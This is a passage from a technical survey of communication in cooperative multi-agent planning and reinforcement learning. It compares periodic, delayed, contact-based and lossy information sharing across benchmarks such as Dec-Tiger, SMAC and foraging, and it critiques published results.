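Goldman and Zilberstein's agents decide when to communicate using a myopic-greedy rule. For every possible distance between the agents, the rule compares the expected cost of staying silent until they meet with the expected cost of walking for t steps, exchanging positions once if they haven't met, and then finishing in silence. The agents communicate at the earliest t at which the exchange lowers the expected cost. Then they reset the clock, set a new meeting point and look up the next time for their new distance. The rule is myopic because each calculation allows for only one more exchange, although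 the agents may make several.

This amounts to periodic sharing with a period that depends on the last snapshot. Both agents know how far apart they were then, so both know when the next exchange is due. The table gives the step of that exchange when each move carries a penalty of 1.

| Chance that a move succeeds | 5 cells apart, exchange costs 0.1 | 5 cells, costs 1 | 5 cells, costs 10 | 18 cells apart, costs 0.1 | 18 cells, costs 1 | 18 cells, costs 10 |
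|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 37 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

Agents wait longer to exchange information when the penalty for communicating is larger. If they are 5 cells apart and each move succeeds with probability p = 0.4, they communicate at step 4 when the penalty is 1 and at step 9 when it is 10. They also wait longer when they are farther apart, unless the penalty is close to zero. The value of p matters mainly when the penalty is large. From 18 cells apart, each agent has nine cells to walk, which takes 45 steps on average if p is 0.2 and about 11 if p is 0.8. With a penalty of 10, agents with p = 0.8 wait until step 12, by which time they have often met and don't need to communicate.

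Goldman and Zilberstein's figures for how much these exchanges help need some care, because they calculated the cost of silence from the formula but estimated all other costs from 1,000 simulated runs. The calculated costs fit a pair that starts in opposite corners and incurs a cost of 1 per agent per step. With p = 0.2, the calculated cost is 104.9. One of the simulated pairs, which communicated only on reaching an area around the meeting point, sent no messages when they cost 10. It was therefore also a silent pair walking to a halfway point, but its cost was 69.3.

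From 18 cells apart with p = 0.2, two agents close the gap by at most 0.4 cells per step on average, so they need at least 45 steps on average however much they share. The simulated pairs that shared at every step needed only 31, so the simulated agents must have started closer together or moved by different rules. The simulated pair that sent no messages is the fairer baseline. The table gives average costs, with the number of exchanges in brackets.

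| Chance that a move succeeds | Silence, calculated | No messages, simulated | Greedy rule, exchange costs 1 | Exchange at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104.9 | 69.3 | 63.8 (6.7) | 62.9 (31.4) |
| 0.4 | 51.5 | 40.5 | 37.8 (3.9) | 37.3 (18.7) |
| 0.6 | 33.5 | 28.2 | 27.2 (2.0) | 26.4 (13.4) |
| 0.8 | 24.3 | 21.1 | 21.3 (1.3) | 20.6 (10.3) |

Against this baseline, constant sharing reduces the cost by 9% at p = 0.2, whereas the calculated column would suggest 40%. The greedy rule does well with few messages when moves are unreliable. With about a fifth of the exchanges, it closes 85% of the gap at p = 0.2 and 86% at p = 0.4. It closes 59% at p = 0.6, and at p = 0.8 it does slightly worse than no communication.

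These costs also seem to exclude message costs. If the greedy pair's 37.8 at p = 0.4 included 3.9 for messages, that pair would have met faster than one that always knew both positions. With message costs added, the greedy pair does slightly worse than the silent one at every level of reliability. One likely reason is that the rule triggers an exchange as soon as it is worth its cost, which may be well before it would be most useful.

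### Dec-Tiger and late information

Dec-Tiger, the two-door problem that Liu and colleagues also used, is small enough that researchers have solved it under several ways of sharing information. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and treasure is behind the other. At each step, each of the two agents opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. When both listen, each gets its own reading of the tiger's position, which is correct 85% of the time. Opening a door resets the problem and places the tiger at random again.

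| What the two agents do | Reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

In the decentralised tiger problem, after both agents have listened once, their readings agree 74.5% of the time, and matching readings are right 97% of the time. Agents that share their readings can wait for a match and then open the other door, which gives an expected reward of 17.9 for that opening. Silent agents can't tell whether their readings match. If each opens a door after a single reading, they open different doors 25.5% of the time, and the expected reward is −12.2. The best silent plan for three steps is to listen twice and then open a door only if one's own two readings agree. Its expected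 reward is 5.19, the optimum Oliehoek and colleagues computed in their work on Q-value functions. With four steps the optimum falls to 4.80, because agents must act at every step and even listening has a reward of −2.

In *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication*, Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis compared instant sharing with sharing one step late:

| Steps | Readings arrive one step late | Readings arrive at once |
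|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.68 | 26.80 |
| 10 | 34.59 | 60.29 |
| 15 | 53.16 | 93.59 |

These values come from an approximate planner. For five steps, the exact optima are also known, and they are 10.68 and 26.81. A one-step delay reduces the pair's return by more than 40% at all three lengths, because the agents must always choose without knowing each other's latest reading.

For ten-step Dec-Tiger, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026), in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, give exact values of 15.18 without communication and 60.51 with full sharing. Sharing one step late gains about 43% of the benefit of full sharing. By the delay theorem, a pair that shares every second step, before it acts, can do at least as well as one whose readings always arrive one step late, so it can also gain at least about 43% of that benefit.

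Delays on real links vary. Spaan, Oliehoek and Vlassis, in *Multiagent Planning under Uncertainty with Stochastic Communication Delays*, modelled this by letting the readings arrive on time with some probability and one step late otherwise. They planned for 20 steps with an approximate method. The value rose steadily with the probability of on-time arrival in all four test problems. The increase was large in Dec-Tiger but only about 1% in GridSmall.

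Spaan and colleagues also tested plans on communication links that differed from the ones the planner had assumed. In one of their problems, two robots have to reach the same corner of a maze and then declare together that they have arrived. A plan built for a link that always delivered readings on time lost much of its value when every reading came late. A plan built for a link that delivered readings on time half the time did well whatever the link's actual quality.

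In a smaller maze, the two robots could choose between two routes to the corner, with a penalty of 0.10 per move on one and 0.15 on the other. They took the lower-penalty route both when readings were always on time, earning 5.73, and when readings were always late, earning 2.61. When readings were late only on that route, the robots switched to the other one, accepting larger penalties in return for timely readings. They earned 5.22, which recovers 84% of the reward lost when readings were always late.

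### Sharing only on contact

Al-Husseini and colleagues built a general model in which agents' actions can affect when they next communicate, which most models of communication don't allow. Each agent has a countdown to the next moment when it can share, and the probabilities for that countdown can depend on the state and on the agents' actions. When several agents' countdowns are at zero, they pool their whole histories through a common memory. At other times, an agent can add only its own actions and observations to what it knows. The model is full sharing if the countdowns are always at zero and an ordinary Dec-POMDP if they never reach zero, and the researchers call the cases in between semi-decentralised. They proved that the model also covers fixed delays and the costly-message model, and that it is as hard as a Dec-POMDP in the worst case.

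Their planner, RS-SDA*, builds a joint policy one decision at a time. For each unfinished policy, it calculates an estimate of the final return that is never too low, and it always extends the policy with the highest estimate. When the policy with the highest estimate is complete, the search can stop, because even the optimistic estimates for the others are no higher. They applied it to five problems, each with two agents and its own rule for contact:

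- **Dec-Tiger.** When both agents listen, they share their histories with probability 0.75.
- **Firefighting.** Two agents fight fires in a row of three houses, and the team loses reward at each step according to how badly the houses burn. The agents share only when they are at the same house.
- **Box pushing.** Either agent can push a small box to the goal for a reward of 10, but a large box, worth 100, needs both. The agents share when both are in a marked area.
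- **Mars.** Two rovers work on a grid of two by two cells. Two of the cells need a sample from one rover, and the other two need both rovers to drill at once. There are three versions, with contact along the right side of the grid, around the sampling sites or around the drilling sites.
- **Medical evacuation.** An aircraft and a boat have to pick up a patient together and deliver the patient to a hospital together. They share only when one of them has reached the site and the other is one cell short of it. For the pickup, it has to be the aircraft that arrives first.

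The table gives the optimal returns for the longest version of each problem that the planner solved within its memory limit under all three ways of sharing.

| Problem and number of steps | No sharing | Sharing on contact | Full sharing | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| Mars, contact at sampling sites, 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
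| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |
| Mars, contact at drilling sites, 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.6% |
| Mars, contact on the right side, 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.8% |
| Box pushing, 4 | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |

The paper's appendix gives the accuracy of listening in Dec-Tiger as 75%, but this should be 85%. Backward induction with full sharing gives 60.51 at 85%, exactly the published figure, and only about 35 at 75%.

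In the firefighting problem, letting agents share information on contact does not raise the optimal value. Even full sharing would add only 0.09, and the contact rule makes that gain hard to get. In the best three-step plan without communication, which Oliehoek and colleagues worked out, the agents start at different houses. They could go to the same house to share information, but the detour would lose at least as much value as the sharing added.

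In box pushing, periodic sharing recovers all of the gain from full sharing, but that gain is less than 1 point on a return of almost 99. Agents see accurately what is in front of them and 90% of their moves succeed, so each can predict fairly well where its partner is. In Dec-Tiger, periodic sharing recovers less than half of the gain from full sharing but more than doubles the return.

In medical evacuation, information becomes much more valuable when the horizon grows from six steps to seven. With six steps, the three values lie between 3.18 and 3.20. A joint pickup earns 5 and each step subtracts 0.3, so a pickup alone yields 3.2, and there seems to be no time for more. With seven steps, the pair can sometimes also deliver the patient, which earns another 12. But an agent that attempts the drop-off alone loses 6, and each agent can sense only whether it has itself arrived. Through contact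 at the hospital, the first agent to arrive learns that its partner is still one cell away, which nearly doubles the return at seven steps.

Al-Husseini and colleagues describe the result as about 96% of the value with full sharing, but the silent pair already gets 49% of it.

### Place, horizon and clock

All three versions of the Mars problem have the same grid, rewards and sensors, and differ only in where the rovers can share information. At six steps, contact around the sampling sites closes none of the gap, while contact around the drilling sites closes over 99% of it. The rovers can share when they are at, or next to, the same site and neither has yet sampled it or, in the drilling version, drilled it. One rover can finish a sampling site alone, which ends contact there. A drilling site stays open for contact until both rovers have come to it, which is when each needs to know what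 the other is doing. The values fit this explanation, though the researchers didn't test it separately.

The number of steps matters as much as the place:

| Where the rovers can share | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around sampling sites | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Along the right side | 0% | 91% | 99.8% |
| Around drilling sites | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

Contact along the right side doesn't help in a four-step task but is almost as good as full sharing in a six-step one. For contact around the sampling sites, the share falls from 53% to zero when the task gets one step longer. Because the values change this much between four and six steps, they give little basis for predicting what would happen over a hundred.

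Exact planners can't get near a hundred steps. In the earlier study by Oliehoek and colleagues, silent four-step Dec-Tiger took between 53 minutes and five days to solve, depending on how tight the planner's optimistic estimates were. Al-Husseini and colleagues needed 6 seconds for nine steps, but 271 seconds for ten. Silent box pushing ran out of 16 GB of memory at five steps, and so did medical evacuation with contact at eight. Their largest problem has 512 states. All of their problems have two agents, and the planner knows every probability in advance, including when the agents will be able to share. We can't tell from these results what a third agent would change, or whether a team learning by trial and error would find the same plans.

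Sharing in these problems also depends on where the agents are or what they do, and none of the planners varied a fixed period k. This probably makes occasional sharing look better than it would with a fixed period. A pair that can share at a certain place can go there when the information is worth the trip, as the robots in the maze did. In the evacuation problem, contact occurs just when one agent has arrived and needs to know about the other. An agent at the hospital that hears nothing also knows that its partner is either beside it or more than one cell away. With a fixed period, snapshots arrive whether or not the agents need them, and the agents may have to act together several steps after the last one.

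## How much standard benchmarks depend on hidden information

Exact planners can handle only a few steps with two agents, so evidence about larger tasks comes from agents that learn by trial and error on standard benchmarks. A benchmark can show a difference between ways of sharing information only if a team that doesn't communicate scores lower than one that shares everything. In the firefighting problem, full sharing added only 0.09 to the optimal return, so an experiment on how often to share would have found almost no difference. Several popular benchmarks have the same weakness, although researchers usually describe them as Dec-POMDPs.

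### Winning without looking

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent controls one unit in a small StarCraft II battle and sees only what is within a certain radius of that unit. Ellis and colleagues found that agents could win many SMAC maps with open-loop policies, which choose actions from the time step alone. Their 2023 benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions in every episode, so a memorised sequence of moves no longer works. They also wanted "meaningful partial observability", where one agent sees something that matters for another agent's choice.

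Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, looked for similar shortcuts elsewhere. A signal has the Markov property if nothing else from the past would improve predictions of the future. The global state has it, but one agent's observation usually doesn't. In theory, an agent compensates by keeping a belief about the state and its teammates. The researchers argue that successful teams often settle on a convention instead.

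The researchers built a Prediction Game to test the idea. At each step, each of four agents picks an action and predicts what the others will pick, and the team's reward depends on how accurate the predictions are. An agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. The researchers trained IPPO agents with and without a recurrent network, which gives an agent memory. They also trained "blind" versions that received no observations.

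| Average return | With memory | Without memory | Blind, with memory | Blind, without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team that trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two members replaced by programmed agents | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because all four had settled on predictable patterns of action. A pair in the two-sensor game that always names the same agreed value also relies on predictability. The convention fails with the programmed agents, which repeat an action for a few steps before moving on to the next.

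The researchers then trained new agents alongside such partners from the start. The partners began each episode at a random point in their cycle, so no fixed agreement could work. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and blind agents failed. The same learning method can therefore produce agents that use what they see if the task requires it.

A team that scores 9 out of about 10 with no input has little to gain from messages. In the first version of the game, silent and communicating teams would score almost the same, but only while the agents kept the partners they had trained with.

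### An audit of 37 scenarios

In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues applied the same idea to seven groups of scenarios. They trained IPPO and MAPPO agents with and without memory, using 10 random seeds and settings tuned for each scenario. For each pair of matched runs, they subtracted the return without memory from the return with it, then tested statistically whether the typical difference was above zero.

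Their other measures use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In the two-sensor game, the uncertainty about the state is 1 bit, and one reading reduces it by about 0.12 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y given Z), is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. Below, U stands for uncertainty (entropy), oᵢ and aᵢ are agent i's current observation and action, and mᵢ is its record of the past. Dividing by U puts each measure on a scale from 0 to 1.

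| Measure | Formula | What it is meant to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation–action relevance | I(oᵢ; aᵢ) / U(aᵢ) | The agent reacts to what it sees now |
| History–action relevance | I(mᵢ; aᵢ given oᵢ) / U(aᵢ given oᵢ) | The agent also uses its past |
| Private information flow | I(mᵢ, oᵢ; aⱼ given mⱼ, oⱼ) / U(aⱼ given mⱼ, oⱼ) | What i knows helps predict what j does, beyond what j knows |
| Action–action coupling | I(aᵢ; aⱼ given oᵢ, oⱼ) / U(aⱼ given oᵢ, oⱼ) | The two agents coordinate at the same moment |
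| Directed action information | Average of I(mᵢ; aⱼ given mⱼ) over the episode / average of U(aⱼ given mⱼ) | Agent i's past influences what j does later |

Finite samples can give positive values even when there is no connection. The researchers therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated the measures, and counted a property as present only if the real value exceeded the shuffled average. They used the highest value across all agents and training methods, so a scenario counts as lacking a property only if no method produced it in any agent.

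The table gives the number of scenarios that passed each test.

| Suite and number of scenarios | Task | Memory raises return | Private information flow | Action coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks, 3 | Points on a plane reach or cover landmarks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps, 9 | Battles modelled on SMAC | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, new maps, 3 | Battles modelled on SMACv2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
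| MaBrax, 5 | Each agent moves some joints of one simulated robot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi, 1 | Card game in which players see all hands except their own | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1, 5 | Cooks share a kitchen that both can see completely | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2, 11 | The same, but with some information hidden | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All 37 | | 16 (43%) | 26 (70%) | 24 (65%) | 30 (81%) |

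Memory was necessary for high returns in only 43% of the 37 scenarios. This figure depends heavily on which scenarios are included, since 16 are Overcooked layouts and memory didn't help in any of them. Five of those layouts have no hidden information. Memory helped in 16 of the other 21 scenarios (76%), including every battle map.

In MaBrax, recurrent agents did better than agents without memory in one of five scenarios. On the simulated ant, their median return was 1,028 lower. Tessera and colleagues (2025) suggest this is because a robot's current joint angles and speeds already determine the best way to move. Blind agents also earned substantial returns on some of these robots, because agents can use a walking rhythm as a convention too.

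The two studies give different explanations for why memory didn't help in Hanabi. The audit attributes this to IPPO and MAPPO, which didn't learn to use a recurrent network well. The 2025 study attributes it partly to the version of the game, in which agents can see the whole discard pile and don't have to remember it. Both explanations may be right. The result applies to the algorithms tested, and a better algorithm might benefit from memory in the same game.

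The particle tasks are the only suite in which every scenario passed all four tests. In one of them, Speaker-Listener, a speaker that cannot move knows the goal and has to guide a listener over a channel that carries three numbers. Memory added 14.8 to the return there, and the speaker's past influenced the listener's actions more than one agent's past influenced another's actions in the other two particle tasks. In Simple Reference, two agents communicate over a channel of ten numbers, and they relied less on memory as training went on. In both tasks, the messages are part of the environment, so even a team trained with plain IPPO communicates.

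### What private information flow can and cannot show

The audit's 70% figure for private information flow does not settle whether sharing would help, because the measure's exact value is always zero when agents act without communication. Agent j chooses its action using only mⱼ and oⱼ, perhaps with some randomness of its own, so once mⱼ and oⱼ are known, nothing in agent i's record can improve a prediction of j's action.

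The positive values must therefore come from estimation error. The estimates rely on limited samples and compressed histories, so they can't hold everything agent j knows exactly constant. Two agents in the same battle see related things, and some of that relation remains in the estimates. Shuffling the actions doesn't correct for this error, because it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation.

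History–action relevance has the same problem. Its exact value is zero for an agent without memory, which can't use its past, but memoryless IPPO agents score 0.07 on one of the original SMAX maps, where MAPPO agents with memory score 0.05. The audit's finding that history use was above the shuffled level in all 37 scenarios is therefore weak evidence. The comparison of returns with and without memory doesn't depend on these estimates and is much stronger.

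Hanabi shows why the measure can't replace a test of communication. Players see everyone's cards but their own, so sharing observations would show each player their own hand, yet the measure detects no private information flow there. It probably does pick up something about how a task is built, since it detected private information flow in 20% of Overcooked V1 layouts and 82% of V2 layouts, which were deliberately designed to hide information. It detected such flow in two thirds of both the old and the new SMAX maps, and Tessera and colleagues conclude that the redesign may not have widened the gap between what teammates know.

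### Comparing silent and sharing teams directly

A direct test is to train one team that uses only local observations and another whose agents all receive every observation. Santos and colleagues did this to choose environments for their experiments on unreliable links. The table gives average returns over three training runs, where higher is better.

| Task | QMIX, silent | QMIX, full sharing | MAPPO, silent | MAPPO, full sharing |
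|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | −380.2 | −373.8 | −401.8 | −404.8 |
| Simple Spread with teammates hidden | −416.1 | −376.4 | −420.3 | −404.5 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, relative positions | 0.308 | 0.335 | 0.211 | 0.197 |
| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid, agents' absolute positions | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Foraging, 8 × 8 grid, agents' absolute positions | 0.978 | 0.971 | 0.486 | 0.489 |
| HearSee | −62.2 | −23.6 | −70.5 | −25.7 |

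In Simple Spread, three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent sees where all the others and the landmarks are, so there is nothing to share. When teammates' positions were removed from the observations, QMIX without communication scored 36 points lower, and full sharing recovered the whole loss.

In the foraging tasks, two agents collect food on a grid and see only what is near them. On the large grid, agents lack information, but sharing observations didn't help at first because each agent observed positions relative to itself. A report of food two cells to the left is of little use if the receiving agent doesn't know where the sender is. Once the observations included agents' absolute positions, full sharing raised QMIX's return from 0.55 to 0.68. On the small grid, the same change made no difference, probably because the agents could already see most of what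 they needed.

Simple Spread passed all four of the audit's tests and had the highest private information flow of the particle tasks, yet Santos and colleagues found no clear gain from sharing information in it. The two studies used different implementations, but their results are compatible because the audit measured how agents behave without messages, while Santos and colleagues measured what messages would add.

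### Needing memory and needing communication

A task requires memory if an agent's past observations contain something useful that its present observation lacks. It requires communication if teammates have useful information that the agent can't work out for itself. These are separate properties, and a task can have either without the other:

| | Teammates' observations add nothing | Teammates' observations add something |
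|---|---|---|
| **Past observations add nothing** | Overcooked V1 | Traffic Junction |
| **Past observations add something** | Oracle | Predator-Prey |

Oracle is a treasure hunt from *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Pritz and Leung, 2025). Three corners of a grid hold treasures, but only one treasure is worth anything. If an agent visits the fourth corner, the location of the valuable treasure appears for one step. All agents have the same observation, so they have nothing to tell each other, but they have to remember the location.

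The other two examples come from *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (2026). In Traffic Junction, agents that can't see each other must cross an intersection. Together, their current positions give the complete state, so an agent that receives them all doesn't need a memory. In Predator-Prey, agents with short-range vision search for stationary prey. An agent may have seen the prey ten steps ago and since lost sight of it, so even the whole team's current observations may not include its location.

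The difference matters for periodic sharing, which requires memory even where constant sharing doesn't, because an agent without memory can use a snapshot only at the step when it arrives. The two tasks also differ in how often agents need a new snapshot. The prey's location doesn't change, so one snapshot that includes it is enough for the rest of the episode, while the positions in Traffic Junction change as the agents move.

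The audit's 43% is a share of the scenarios in this table. The other 57% include Hanabi, where sharing observations would change the game completely, and Overcooked V1, where it would change nothing.

### Inferring what an agent cannot see

If agents cannot share information, each can try to infer the hidden part of the state from its own history. *GlobeDiff* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples in several small steps, here five. A single local observation can fit many different global states, and a model that predicts only one state tends to produce an average of them, which may be an impossible state. GlobeDiff instead draws one of the plausible states at random.

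Training uses the true global state, which is available in the simulator. One network encodes this state as 16 numbers that indicate which of the possible states it is. A second network learns to predict this code from local information alone. During execution, the agents use only the second network, generate a state and choose an action as if that state were real.

Yang and colleagues first checked whether SMACv2 was a suitable test. When they cut each agent's sight range from 9 to 3, MAPPO's win rate fell by only 0.03. SMACv2 prevents agents from winning without using their observations, but they didn't need to see far. Yang and colleagues therefore made the maps harder by removing the enemies' unit types and hit points from the observations. The table gives win rates over three random seeds.

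| Map | Input for inferring the state | MAPPO | GlobeDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMM2 | Agent's own history | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | Agent's own history | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 6h vs 8z | Agent's own history | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Zerg 5v5 | All agents' observations | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Protoss 5v5 | All agents' observations | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Terran 5v5 | All agents' observations | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Zerg 10v10 | All agents' observations | 0.13 | 0.25 |
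| Zerg 10v11 | All agents' observations | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Terran 10v11 | All agents' observations | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Only the first three rows are results for communication-free execution. On the six SMACv2 maps, each agent receives every teammate's observation at every step, which is persistent all-to-all communication.

The gains are large where agents use only their own history. They probably don't come from network size alone, but the evidence for this is weak. MAPPO's win rate on these three maps fell to 0.01 when it was given about as many parameters as GlobeDiff, probably because the larger network failed to train. GlobeDiff also had the benefit of a dataset of true states before training began.

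Pritz and Leung separate inferring the state from learning to act. Their method, Belief-I2Q, first collects a small amount of data from agents that move at random and labels it with the true states. Each agent then trains a conditional variational autoencoder that turns its own history into a belief, a probability distribution over states. During reinforcement learning, the agents no longer see the true state. Each one trains independently on its observation and the average of several samples from its belief.

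They compared it with two methods that use recurrent networks but no belief model, on four grid tasks with three random seeds each. Belief-I2Q reached higher returns in three of them:

- **Oracle**, the treasure hunt.
- **Gathering**, in which agents collect treasures scattered over the grid and each sees a limited area around itself.
- **Escape Room**, in which agents explore a grid to find the keys to an exit.

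These results provide little evidence about teams that don't communicate, because the agents don't have to infer what a teammate has seen. In Oracle, all agents see the same thing. In Gathering, the environment combines what all agents see into one observation. In Escape Room, the observation contains all explored areas, apparently including those explored by teammates.

The fourth task, HoneyComb, does depend on hidden information. Ten agents start in the middle of a hexagonal field with six reward sites, two of which give larger rewards, and they earn a bonus for arriving at the same site. Only two agents know which sites give the larger rewards. Belief-I2Q and both of the other methods did poorly.

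### What inference cannot supply

In HearSee, one agent knows where the landmark is but never receives information about its own position, and it starts each episode in a random place. It therefore can't work out where it is, however good its model is. With IQL, the team's return was −114.5 without communication and −24.5 with full sharing.

Yang and colleagues' own error bound shows this limit. They proved that the expected squared distance between the generated state and the true one is at most

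2W² + 4 Var(s given x),

where W is the distance between the learned and the true distribution of states, and Var(s given x) is the spread of the states that fit the agent's input x. Better training reduces W. But the second term depends only on what x contains, so the agent has to receive different information to reduce it.

HoneyComb is less clear-cut, because agents' movements can reveal the hidden fact. If the two informed agents head for a better site, the others can see them move and follow. But the belief model learned from agents that moved at random, so their movements carried no information about the reward. An agent can learn from a teammate's behaviour only if the teammate acts on what it knows and the observer has learned to interpret that behaviour. In Oracle, by contrast, the answer appears in the observation.

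Inference also can't create common information about events during the episode. In the two-sensor game, each agent can calculate its exact belief, yet the silent pair still can't score above 0.50. Sampling a state from the belief, as GlobeDiff does, would do worse here, because each agent would name the correct value with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and both would be right only 34% of the time.

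The agents' estimates can also drift apart over time. In *Communications-free Collective Intelligence Via Allocentric Belief* (2026), each agent estimates the team's state from its history of watching the same external actor. These estimates differ less than estimates based on each agent's separate view. Shared observation replaces messages, so the method works only when the agents have something they can all watch and watching it reveals what the team needs to know.

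### Reading claims that silence costs nothing

Even a correct finding that communication-free agents do as well as communicating ones can be weak evidence about the value of communication. The agents may already see everything relevant, as in Simple Spread, or they may have learned a convention that fails with new partners, as in the Prediction Game. Readers can check what each agent observes and whether the agents were tested with unfamiliar teammates.

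The messages may also lack information the team needs. On most maps, GlobeDiff did better than CommFormer, whose agents exchange messages. But on the modified StarCraft maps, no agent observes the enemies' types or hit points, so teammates can't report them. A comparison on those maps mainly tests how well agents infer facts hidden from everyone, which is only one of the two harms of a limited view.

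Some recent studies choose tasks where sharing is more likely to matter. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a version of StarCraft in which success depends more on communication, and foraging tasks in which agents can see only one cell away. *HiComm* (2026) compares its method with both a team that never communicates and a team that observes everything. The scores show whether there is a gap between those two teams and, if so, what share of it the method closes.

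The score of agents that share all observations is only useful if they learned well. Yang and colleagues found that on some of their SMACv2 maps, MAPPO agents that received all observations did worse than agents that received only their own. A team that doesn't communicate can match such agents and still do much worse than the best a communicating team could do.

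## Experiments that vary how often information arrives

Comparing a silent team with a fully sharing one measures only the difference between the two extremes. To study the cases in between, researchers take a task where that difference is large and vary how much of the teammates' information gets through. The most thorough experiment of this kind is by Santos and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of the study that introduced HearSee. Their links fail at random, so they did not test a fixed sharing period, but their results provide substantial evidence about how agents cope with interruptions in communication.

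### One team for every quality of link

In the main tests, every link in the communication matrix works with the same probability p. The researchers drew p uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode and did not tell the agents its value. On average half of the observations arrived, but in one episode out of ten p was below 0.1 throughout.

They combined each method with IQL, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO, trained every combination three times and tested each trained team on 100 episodes. At every value of p, agents that use shared information received the full joint observation at the first step. Four of the six tasks appeared earlier: HearSee, SpeakerListener, foraging on the 15 × 15 grid with absolute positions, and SpreadBlindfold, which is Simple Spread with teammates hidden. In SpreadXY-2, two agents cover two landmarks without colliding. One sees both agents' horizontal positions, and the other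 sees their vertical positions. In SpreadXY-4, two such pairs cover four landmarks.

### Predicting the missing observations

Every agent's network in this study expects the joint observation as its input, so something has to stand in for the parts that don't arrive. Santos and colleagues propose a method called MARO, short for multi-agent reconstruction of observations. During training, when all observations are available, a recurrent network learns to predict how each agent's observation will change from one step to the next. During execution, every agent runs its own copy:

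1. At the first step, the agent stores the joint observation it receives.
2. The network predicts the change in every agent's observation, and the agent adds these changes to its stored values to estimate the next joint observation.
3. When the next step comes, the agent overwrites the estimates with whatever observations arrive and keeps the estimates for the rest.
4. The agent chooses its action from this mixture and returns to step 2.

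An estimate can therefore be based on an earlier estimate, and errors build up until a real observation replaces the estimate. The agents also receive different observations, so their estimates of the same teammate can differ.

The simplest alternative trains a team on full observations and replaces missing ones with zeros during execution. Message dropout also uses zeros, but it removes observations at random during training too, so the agents learn to act without them. Kim et al. (2019) introduced the technique in *Message-Dropout* and found that a suitable dropout rate made training faster and improved the final result. A variant adds a flag for each observation to mark it as real or missing. The two extremes of the comparison are a team that shares nothing and a team that shares everything. The table gives average returns with IQL.

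| Task | Own observations only | Full sharing in training, zeros for gaps | Dropout with flags | MARO | Full sharing | Share of the gap MARO closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakerListener | −40.0 | −45.3 | −25.5 | −25.3 | −24.2 | 93% |
| HearSee | −114.5 | −64.0 | −34.1 | −29.6 | −24.5 | 94% |
| SpreadXY-2 | −199.6 | −202.9 | −160.7 | −148.0 | −139.4 | 86% |
| SpreadXY-4 | −1225.5 | −1161.2 | −1164.5 | −988.3 | −902.3 | 73% |
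| SpreadBlindfold | −425.1 | −415.5 | −400.5 | −399.3 | −395.4 | 87% |
| Foraging | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.48 | −30% |

In five of the six tasks, MARO closed between 73% and 94% of the gap with half the observations on average. Dropout with flags did nearly as well in three of those five, but it closed only 19% of the gap in SpreadXY-4, where each agent needs a coordinate that only its partner can see and must avoid two other agents.

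Santos and colleagues report that in 22 of 24 combinations across all four algorithms, MARO did at least as well as every other method that has to cope with missing observations. The 24 combinations are not fully independent. When every agent's input includes all observations, the critics in IPPO and MAPPO have the same information, so the two algorithms become almost the same. In HearSee, MARO's score is −31.4 with both.

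The teams are also small, and the predictor is tested only on agents it trained with. A teammate's next position depends on its policy, so the predictor may predict unfamiliar partners badly.

### Losing messages after training with them

A team that learned to depend on full information sharing can do worse with partial sharing than a team that never shared. In foraging with QMIX, agents that trained on full observations and then received zeros for the missing ones scored 0.25, while agents that had never received a teammate's observation scored 0.55. The team that received zeros had the lower average in 15 of the 24 combinations, although some of the differences are small.

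Part of the problem is that zero is a legitimate value. In a task with coordinates, a row of zeros can describe a teammate standing still in the middle of the map, and an agent that always had real data in training has not learned to interpret it differently.

Santos and colleagues thought MARO had a milder version of this problem. Its agents had also trained only on real observations, so they had never had to rely almost entirely on predictions. The researchers therefore trained a second version, randomly replacing observations with MARO's predictions during training. The table gives the foraging results.

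| Method | IQL | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own observations only | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
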